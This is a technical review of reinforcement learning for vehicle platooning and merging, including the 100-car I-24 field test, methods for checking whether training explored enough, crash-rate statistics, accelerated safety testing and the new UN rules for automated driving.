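*Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains vehicles to decide when to join a platoon, while fixed models control how they follow. Each of the 1,000 simulated vehicles, all in one lane, is automated, connected, both or neither. Each connected vehicle chooses whether to join based on its headway, and on its own type and platoon position and those of its four nearest neighbours. The policy is trained with PPO, using a reward that weights road capacity and a stability criterion equally and adds a large penalty for losing too much capacity.

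Compared with letting every eligible vehicle join, the learned policy reduced the average platoon size by a quarter, to 5.8 vehicles. The stability criterion rose from −2.15 to −1.55, and capacity fell by 4.6%, from 2,217 to 2,115 vehicles per hour. Under the usual form of this criterion, small disturbances die out only if the value is above zero, so traffic was still unstable, but less so. When few vehicles were CAVs, the policy also roughly halved the peak of a collision-risk measure. Qin and colleagues assume that messages arrive without delay and that platoons form instantly, so their results probably overstate how stable the traffic would be on a real road.

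In *Reinforcement Learning with Distributed MPC for Fuel-Efficient Platoon Control*, Mallick, Battocletti and colleagues (2026) use learning only to choose gears. A conventional controller repeatedly plans each vehicle's speed a short way ahead, but it would take too long if it also had to choose the best gears. If a vehicle can shift down, stay in gear or shift up at each step, a ten-step plan has 59,049 possible gear sequences. A learned policy therefore picks the sequence, and the controller plans the speed around it.

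Mallick and colleagues train the policy on a single vehicle that follows a set trajectory, then use it throughout the platoon. Training on one vehicle avoids having partners whose behavior changes as they learn, but the training trajectories need to include the speed waves that a vehicle far back in a platoon would encounter. Their performance measure adds fuel use to errors in position and speed, and a platoon can score well on it even if small errors grow from one vehicle to the next.

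In *Communication-Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train all the vehicles in a platoon at once. Each vehicle shares a compressed version of its value estimates with its neighbours, so no central computer is needed. They found that independent learners did well in simple cruise-control tasks but fell short in more complicated ones. They also point out that many earlier learning studies had only two vehicles, too few to show whether a speed wave keeps growing.

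### A learned correction with a proved bound

Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026), in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, add a small neural network to a conventional controller. The conventional controller keeps each follower behind the vehicle in front by one metre plus the distance it travels in one second. Its design ensures that the control signal does not grow from vehicle to vehicle at any frequency. An observer estimates effects the vehicle model leaves out, such as unexpected resistance, and the network corrects some of the remaining error.

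They train the network on stored trajectories and afterwards adjust its parameters to limit its gain, which is the largest possible ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input. For a single vehicle, the condition is

$$\gamma_d\,\gamma_m<1$$

where $\gamma_d$ bounds how strongly a disturbance affects the vehicle's errors, and $\gamma_m$ bounds how strongly the network reacts to those errors. If $\gamma_d$ is 4, for example, the network's gain must be below 0.25. Any disturbance that the correction itself causes then shrinks each time it goes round the loop. A stricter version of the condition covers the whole platoon.

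This design separates safety from exploration. If the stored trajectories contain too few braking waves, the network may make poor corrections, but the limit on its gain still holds. However, the guarantee is weaker than a ratio below 1, because with the network switched on, the proof allows a disturbance to grow up to a fixed limit that does not depend on the length of the platoon. The proof also ignores limits on how hard and how suddenly a vehicle can accelerate or brake, which a severe wave would reach.

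Delgado and colleagues tested the controller on three model cars, a leader and two followers. The correction reduced errors in relative speed by 33% for the first follower and 30% for the second, and it reduced spacing errors by 41% for the first and 12% for the second. Because spacing improved more for the first follower, the second follower's spacing error was 63% of the first's without the correction and 93% with it. The test had too few followers to show how the errors would develop along a platoon of 20.

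These studies differ in how directly they address string stability:

| Study | Learned part | Evidence about string stability | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | One vehicle's speed control | Speed oscillation of each following vehicle | Fuel savings |
| Wen and colleagues | Powertrain time constant | Mathematical proof | Spacing and estimation errors |
| Qin and colleagues | Which vehicles join platoons | Calculated criterion for small disturbances | Capacity and collision risk |
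| Mallick and colleagues | Gear choice | Not part of the performance measure | Fuel use and tracking error |
| Delgado and colleagues | Correction to a conventional controller | Proof that growth is bounded | Speed and spacing errors |

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The main evidence from real roads comes from a test near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. It followed experiments on circular tracks. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes one in which human drivers on a single-lane ring soon produced a stop-and-go wave. The wave disappeared when the researchers switched on automatic speed control in one car, and returned when its driver took over again. This is strong evidence that the control removed the wave, but no other traffic could join the ring or change lanes. Ameli, Work and colleagues (2024) explain in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field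 test for the CIRCLES consortium* that the Nashville test examined whether the effect also occurs in dense traffic on an open highway.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two layers of the system. A central speed planner combined commercial traffic data, about three minutes old, with reports that the 100 cars sent every second. About once a minute, it gave each lane a target speed, usually the average over a stretch of road ahead. If traffic is moving at 60 mph on half of that stretch and at 30 mph on the other half, the target is 45 mph. The car slows down early and opens a gap, which lets it brake less when it reaches the jam.

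On 97 of the 100 cars, a policy trained with PPO turned this target into cruise-control settings. The policy received the car's speed, the target speed, the current settings and whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres, but not the distance to that vehicle. It chose a maximum speed and one of three headways (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds), and a computer entered them as if a driver had pressed the buttons. The system kept the maximum speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed, and always between 20 and 73 mph. The car's own cruise control handled the following and braking, so it protected against dangerous choices much as a safety filter would.

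The policy learned in simulation, with the reward

$$r=1-c_1a^2-c_2(v-v_{\text{target}})^2-c_3\bar E-c_4\,I$$

Here $\bar E$ is average fuel consumption, $I$ is 1 if the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise, and the $c$ terms are weights. The reward favours smooth, economical driving but does not include the ratio between successive disturbances.

To simulate cruise control, the team drove a Nissan Leaf from many starting speeds and with many speed settings to get the varied inputs needed to identify the system. They assumed the resulting model was close enough to the cruise control of the Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s in the test. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this kind of training in a simulation of one lane of traffic. The simulation uses recorded highway trajectories, so the policy is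 trained on real stop-and-go waves, and it includes a model of lane changes fitted to data.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as scaling up single-agent algorithms. The test therefore shows that a learned policy can run on a large fleet of ordinary cars, but it did not test vehicles that had explored together.

Cameras along four miles of the highway recorded the movements of every vehicle. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) uses these recordings to show that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced speed oscillations and speed differences between vehicles. That car ran a hand-designed controller, so the result is evidence that a controlled car can damp waves, but not that the learned policy does. For the learned controllers, *Scaling Up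 Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars.

That figure is much less certain than the result on the ring. Nobody can repeat a rush hour without the controlled cars, so any estimate depends on a comparison with other places or times, where traffic may have differed for other reasons. The team could also change controllers overnight in response to the previous day's data, which makes days harder to compare. Because the speed planner and the learned policy worked together, the saving does not show how much the policy contributed. Lower fuel use is only indirect evidence of string stability. A direct test would use the camera recordings to compare the size of individual waves just ahead of a controlled car with their size several vehicles behind it.

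## Judging whether exploration was sufficient before release

A fleet that finishes training with few crashes may have learned to merge well, or it may never have met the situations in which it would crash. To find out which, engineers first check the training records to see which situations the vehicles covered, how random their choices were, and how much the results differed between runs. They then run new simulated drives with learning and exploration switched off, where they force unusual manoeuvres, change the partner vehicles, disturb the traffic and remove the safety filter.

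A high average reward cannot replace these tests, because a small gain on every drive can outweigh a rare disaster. In Chen and colleagues' merging simulator, driving 1 m/s faster adds 0.05 points per decision, or 5 points over a full episode of 100 decisions, while a crash subtracts 200 points. Ignoring discounting and the reward lost after a crash, a policy that drives 1 m/s faster but crashes in one more of every 40 episodes has the same average score as the slower policy.

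### Coverage of joint situations

Coverage is how often the vehicles practised each relevant combination of circumstances. For a merge, engineers might record which vehicle is ahead (ramp, mainline or neither), gap size (four categories), closing speed (four categories), traffic density (three categories), and whether the mainline vehicle is a CAV or human-driven. That gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations. Han and colleagues also look at exploration patterns when they evaluate TPE-MARL.

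The records should show how often the vehicles encountered each situation, what they tried and how it ended. A policy passes if the vehicles tried both merging orders many times in every situation that the intended road produces, and completed merges in each. It fails if real traffic regularly produces a situation that training did not. Recorded traffic shows how much a gap in coverage matters. If 2% of recorded merges occur in rarely practised situations, a fleet that makes 10,000 merges a day will make about 200 in such situations daily.

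Good coverage is only weak evidence that the vehicles explored enough, although poor coverage is strong evidence that they didn't. A full coverage map can be misleading if most visits date from early training, when the vehicles drove too badly to benefit from them. Learners can also draw the wrong conclusion from ample experience. Castellini and colleagues' independent learners had sampled every joint action many times and still preferred the safe one.

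### Randomness over the course of training

Engineers should plot the policy's entropy separately for each kind of situation and mark when the vehicles first completed cooperative merges. In a good run, entropy at the ramp stays high until these merges are common, then falls as the vehicles settle on one way of merging. If it collapses earlier, the vehicles stopped exploring before they had found the manoeuvre.

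Averaging entropy over the whole drive can hide this collapse. Suppose 95% of decisions are ordinary cruising, with an entropy of 0.95, and the other 5% are merging decisions, with an entropy of 0.05. The average is about 0.9, which seems adequate given the maximum of 1.61 for five actions, but the vehicles pick the same action more than 99% of the time when merging.

This test is of little use for epsilon-greedy learners, because the engineers set the share of random actions. High entropy also doesn't show that the vehicles ever tried the right actions together.

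### Spread between training runs

Engineers repeat the training with different random seeds and compare the finished policies. They pass if they earn similar rewards and handle merges equally well. If only one run in ten finds a much better manoeuvre, exploration was too unreliable.

Runs can also agree because they all got stuck on the same inferior plan, as Zhu and colleagues' independent learners apparently did under the larger penalty. If one run in five would find a better plan, the chance that five runs all miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance that ten do is 11%. Even if ten runs out of ten settle on the same cautious plan, the share of runs that would find a better one could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

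Training runs with equal rewards can also learn different conventions. If half the runs learn "ramp first" and the others "mainline first", each policy works when every vehicle uses it, but vehicles from different runs would follow conflicting rules. Engineers should keep all the policies because they are useful as partners in a later test.

### Forced departures from the usual manoeuvre

To test whether exploration was sufficient, engineers override the vehicles' choices for a few seconds, hand back control, and record what follows. They then compare the reward with the value the critic predicted. If the critic predicted 12 points for a manoeuvre but 200 forced attempts average 3, the critic has overrated something the vehicles rarely tried.

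A policy passes if no forced manoeuvre earns more reward than the policy's own choice and the vehicles recover safely afterwards. It fails if a small departure from that choice leads to a crash.

Forcing one vehicle at a time to follow a different plan can produce a misleading pass on the test. If both vehicles in the merging game always slow down, forcing only one to follow plan A leaves the payoff unchanged, so engineers have to force both at once.

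Eight vehicles form 28 pairs, and with nine actions each, there are 2,268 paired departures to try at any moment. A simulator can easily run them all. Longer manoeuvres need scripts, however, and engineers can only script the ones they think of. A policy that passes did at least as well as the alternatives tested, but better ones may exist.

### Unfamiliar partners

The next test should put the policy in traffic with vehicles controlled by policies from other training runs, older versions of itself, rule-based drivers with different habits, and simulated human drivers. A policy passes if it completes nearly as many merges with these partners as with its own copies, without more crashes. A large drop in completed merges suggests that it learned a convention that other drivers don't share.

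Testing on new roads is not enough to show that vehicles have explored sufficiently. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, vehicles collided at a rate of 0.38% in the training scenes and 0.44% in new ones. The small difference shows that they had not simply memorised the training scenes. But the same network controlled all the moving vehicles in both cases, so the results are little evidence of how they would cope with vehicles controlled differently.

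A vehicle's passing result can also be misleading if its partners always give way, because a vehicle that forces its way in will then do well. Engineers should therefore record how hard the partners had to brake.

Test partners also lose their value once engineers tune the policy to them. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that manufacturers can overfit to known test scenarios, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios. A development team can likewise hold back some partners until the final test.

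### Injected disturbances

Engineers can test a fleet by braking a leading vehicle, delaying messages, reducing the grip of the road or stopping a vehicle in the lane. The fleet passes if its vehicles avoid collisions and resume driving afterwards without blocking one another. A line of vehicles must also show string stability, meaning that the disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

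A weak policy can look stable if the disturbances are too small, the tests end too soon, or only one vehicle is disturbed at a time. If ten vehicles each lost their connection independently for 1% of the time, they would almost never all lose it together. But if they share a mobile network, one fault can disconnect all ten, so the tests should include failures that affect the whole fleet at once.

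### With and without the safety filter

The filter may be the reason a fleet has no crashes, so engineers should repeat the same simulated drives with the filter off. The filter's effect is easier to see if both drives in each pair start from the same situation and use the same random numbers for the other traffic.

Suppose that in 1,000 paired drives, 30 crash only when the filter is off, and 40 fail to finish the merge only when it is on. The filter prevented 30 crashes but blocked 40 merges that would have succeeded. A policy passes if both numbers are low and it completes its merges whether the filter is on or off.

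A policy can get good results without the filter by avoiding tight merges, so engineers have to compare the number of merges attempted. Passing the test also would not justify removing the filter on the road, where vehicles will meet situations that the test left out.

### How many clean drives are enough?

If each drive has a crash probability of $p$, the chance of $n$ independent drives without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the crash rate:

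$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 episodes without a crash, the true crash rate could still be 1%. If the fleet makes 10,000 merges a day, that rate would mean 100 crashes a day.

The calculation for distance works the same way. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States. A fleet would have to drive about 2.4 million km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than that. With 50 vehicles each driving 200 km a day, this would take 240 days.

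Such a strict test will also reject many good fleets. One that is twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 2.4 million km without a crash. A longer test can allow some crashes and still support the same conclusion:

| Crashes allowed | Distance needed | Chance that a fleet twice as safe as humans passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 3.8 million km | 31% |
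| 2 | 5.0 million km | 39% |
| 5 | 8.4 million km | 57% |

Before the test begins, engineers should choose how far the vehicles will drive and how many crashes are allowed. If they keep driving until the result looks good, these percentages no longer apply.

The choice of benchmark matters even more. About 74,000 crash-free kilometres would be enough if the benchmark were the San Francisco ride-hailing study's rate of one crash per 24,800 km. The International Transport Forum cautions against simple comparisons between automated and human driving and recommends comparing like with like. For a merging policy, that means comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers at similar ramps, using the same definition of a crash.

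The formula also assumes that the drives are independent. If 300 drives consist of 30 traffic situations with ten slightly different versions of each, they provide less evidence than drives in 300 separate situations. With a correlation of 0.3 between versions, they provide as much evidence as about 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 81, independent drives, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.7%.

Choosing the best of many policies causes a similar problem. A policy with a true crash rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a crash. If a team tests 20 such policies for 300 episodes each, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have no crashes. The team should therefore choose a policy with one set of episodes and measure its crash rate with another.

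A simulator can cover 2.4 million km quickly and cheaply, but the result applies only to the simulator's roads and drivers.

### Concentrating on dangerous encounters

Accelerated testing makes dangerous encounters more common, then corrects the result for their real frequency. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 merges, and a policy crashes in 2% of those cut-ins but never otherwise. Its true crash rate is two per million merges, so ordinary testing would take about 50 million merges to produce 100 crashes.

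If engineers put a cut-in into half of the test merges, 10,000 merges contain 5,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 10,000, again two per million, but from 5,000 times fewer merges. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

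where $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the probability of that encounter in real traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test.

The difficult part is choosing which encounters to make common. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to decide which dangerous manoeuvres to make and when. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because most moments of a drive don't affect safety. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones, so the learner trained on a dense sequence of critical decisions.

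They then put a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. Their method evaluated the vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing, so a test that normally takes 2.4 million km would need between 24 and 2,400 km.

Such methods usually use a stand-in model of the vehicle to choose the manoeuvres. If the real vehicle fails in different situations from the model, the estimate becomes less precise. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, reduce this problem by using the test results to adjust the estimate afterwards.

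Reweighting cannot correct for an encounter that the test never produces. If a policy crashes when two assertive drivers close the same gap, and no test includes that case, the estimated crash rate will be too low and the result will not show the error. For a cooperating fleet, engineers also need to know how often its vehicles will meet one another in each situation. They cannot get these frequencies from recordings of human traffic, so they should repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

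### Rules on automated driving and learning in use

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor the vehicles after release.

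The rules come in two versions. Lawyers Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must write it into their own law before it becomes binding.

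Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission (2022) issued in August 2022. In the United States, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, sought views on the global draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). It is also updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

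These rules leave much of the choice of tests to the manufacturer. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, monitoring and a "safety case" than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer that trains vehicles by trial and error could use the tests in this section as part of that evidence.

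Sandhu and colleagues report that the framework assumes vehicles will not learn on the road in ways that change their driving in real time, which they describe as a prohibition on self-modifying AI. This assumption continues an older view among regulators. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the UN working party on automated vehicles held that new versions of safety-relevant AI software need approval before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union said developers would need to freeze and test such software first.

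Engineers also have good technical reasons to freeze a policy. Test results may no longer apply once the policy changes, and exploration on the road would put other people at risk. If 1,000 vehicles each make five decisions a second and only 0.1% of those are random, the fleet takes about five random actions every second.

Learning on the road is easiest to justify where simulators are poor, as Psarou and colleagues argue they are for route choice. But choosing a slow route is much less dangerous than trying an unfamiliar merge. For merging, a safer compromise is to collect data on the road, train a new version in the simulator, and test it before release.

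### Shadow running and small fleets

In shadow running, the new policy receives live data and proposes actions while a human or an older system drives. This is a good test of coverage because engineers can see where its proposals differ from the driver's actions, how often a safety filter would have rejected a proposal, and which joint situations occur on the road but not in the training records.

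A test in which a human drives and the policy only proposes actions cannot show what would have happened if the vehicle had carried out a proposal. If the policy proposes merging and the human driver waits, nobody learns whether the mainline vehicle would have made room. A cooperative policy's proposals can therefore match the decisions of careful human drivers for months without anyone having tested its cooperation.

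A small fleet tests real reactions, but its vehicles rarely meet one another. If CAVs are spread evenly through traffic, the chance of such a meeting depends strongly on their share:

| CAV share of traffic | Both vehicles in a merge are CAVs | Four neighbouring vehicles are all CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 40% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 39 |

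A trial with 1% CAVs could run for years and reveal almost nothing about how four of them behave together, because they would rarely meet. In route-choice experiments by Psarou and colleagues, a single learning vehicle did no harm, but a 15% share could disrupt traffic. Before expanding the trial, a team should bring its vehicles together on a test track or at one well-supervised ramp, so that they meet often.

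Each expansion should require a minimum number of merges and set limits on crashes, near misses and unfinished merges. The International Transport Forum recommends that authorities require reports of incidents, distance driven and road type. Without the distance and road type, nobody can tell whether incidents became more frequent or the fleet drove more.

Near misses provide evidence sooner than crashes. A European Commission document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports a test of warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway separated crashes from normal driving slightly better than time to collision, scoring 0.883 against 0.832 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Monitoring should also count completed merges, so that a fleet cannot score well by waiting.

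### When driverless vehicles blocked streets

In August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said a large festival had overloaded the mobile network, which delayed communication with its vehicles.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its vehicles treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some vehicles waited too long for an answer.

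In both cases, many vehicles depended on a shared service that slowed down for all of them at once, so testing vehicles one at a time can miss such failures. Neither company blamed too little exploration. If remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute, 1,200 vehicles will be waiting after half an hour, and the last of them will wait another 20 minutes. Engineers should test what the fleet does when requests are never answered.

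In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The new UN framework also requires a way to disable automated driving remotely. Engineers should check where vehicles would stop if someone used it on the whole fleet during rush hour.

### Retraining from road data

A frozen policy does not explore, so its records show only the results of its usual choices. If vehicles always wait at a busy ramp, even a million recordings contain no evidence of what would have happened if one had made room. Training only on these recordings could strengthen the habit of waiting.

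Road data are more useful for finding situations that the simulator lacked. Engineers can rebuild those situations in the simulator, vary them and let the vehicles explore there. The retrained network then has to repeat the old tests and take any new ones, because a network can lose one skill while learning another.

The new version also has to drive alongside the version it replaces. If half of the fleet has received an update, about half of all meetings between two of its vehicles will involve different versions. If both versions would go first in the same encounter, the update could bring back the conflicting plans that training had removed.

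How much outside scrutiny each update will get is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a Dutch proposal from October 2026 for an "AI management system", which would check how a company manages its data, testing and changes instead of requiring every model update to be approved again. Updates would be faster, but safety would depend more on the quality of the company's own tests.

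### A review of an imagined merging policy

Suppose a team wants to release a merging policy on 50 vehicles. In 3,000 independent simulated episodes with a safety filter, it had no crashes and completed 96% of its merges. The team also ran the other tests:

| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 280 of 288 situations have at least 500 visits. The other eight involve a mainline driver who speeds up, and make up 1.5% of recorded merges. | Fail, with a clear gap |
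| Randomness | Entropy at the ramp fell to 0.1 before cooperative merges became common. | Fail |
| Training runs | Nine of ten runs wait for a gap. In the tenth, mainline vehicles make room and traffic moves faster. | Fail |
| Forced departures | Average reward rises from 41 to 47 when both vehicles follow a script for making room. | Fail |
| Unfamiliar partners | Completed merges fall to 88% with policies from other runs and 71% with assertive drivers. | Fail |
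| Disturbances | In 4 of 200 trials, losing all messages for ten seconds leaves vehicles permanently stopped. | Fail |
| Filter off | Nine crashes in 1,000 episodes | The policy still depends on the filter |

The clean record puts the crash rate below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence, but only in the simulator and with the filter on. At 1,000 merges a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean about one crash a day. So the record would not justify release even if the policy had passed every other test.

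The runs and the forced departures together give the strongest evidence of too little exploration. In one run the vehicles found a better manoeuvre, and running the script confirmed that it earns more under the team's own reward. The early fall in entropy suggests when exploration in the other runs became too limited to find it. More exploration may not help the stopped vehicles, however, if they have no rule for driving without messages.

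The team should return to a policy checkpoint from before the entropy fell and let pairs of vehicles explore the same plan together. It should add mainline drivers who speed up, and a fallback for lost messages. After retraining, it should repeat all the tests with new episodes and held-out partners. If the new version passes, the team can freeze it and run it in shadow mode at the real ramp. The first few vehicles should then merge there under supervision, close enough together to meet one another regularly.
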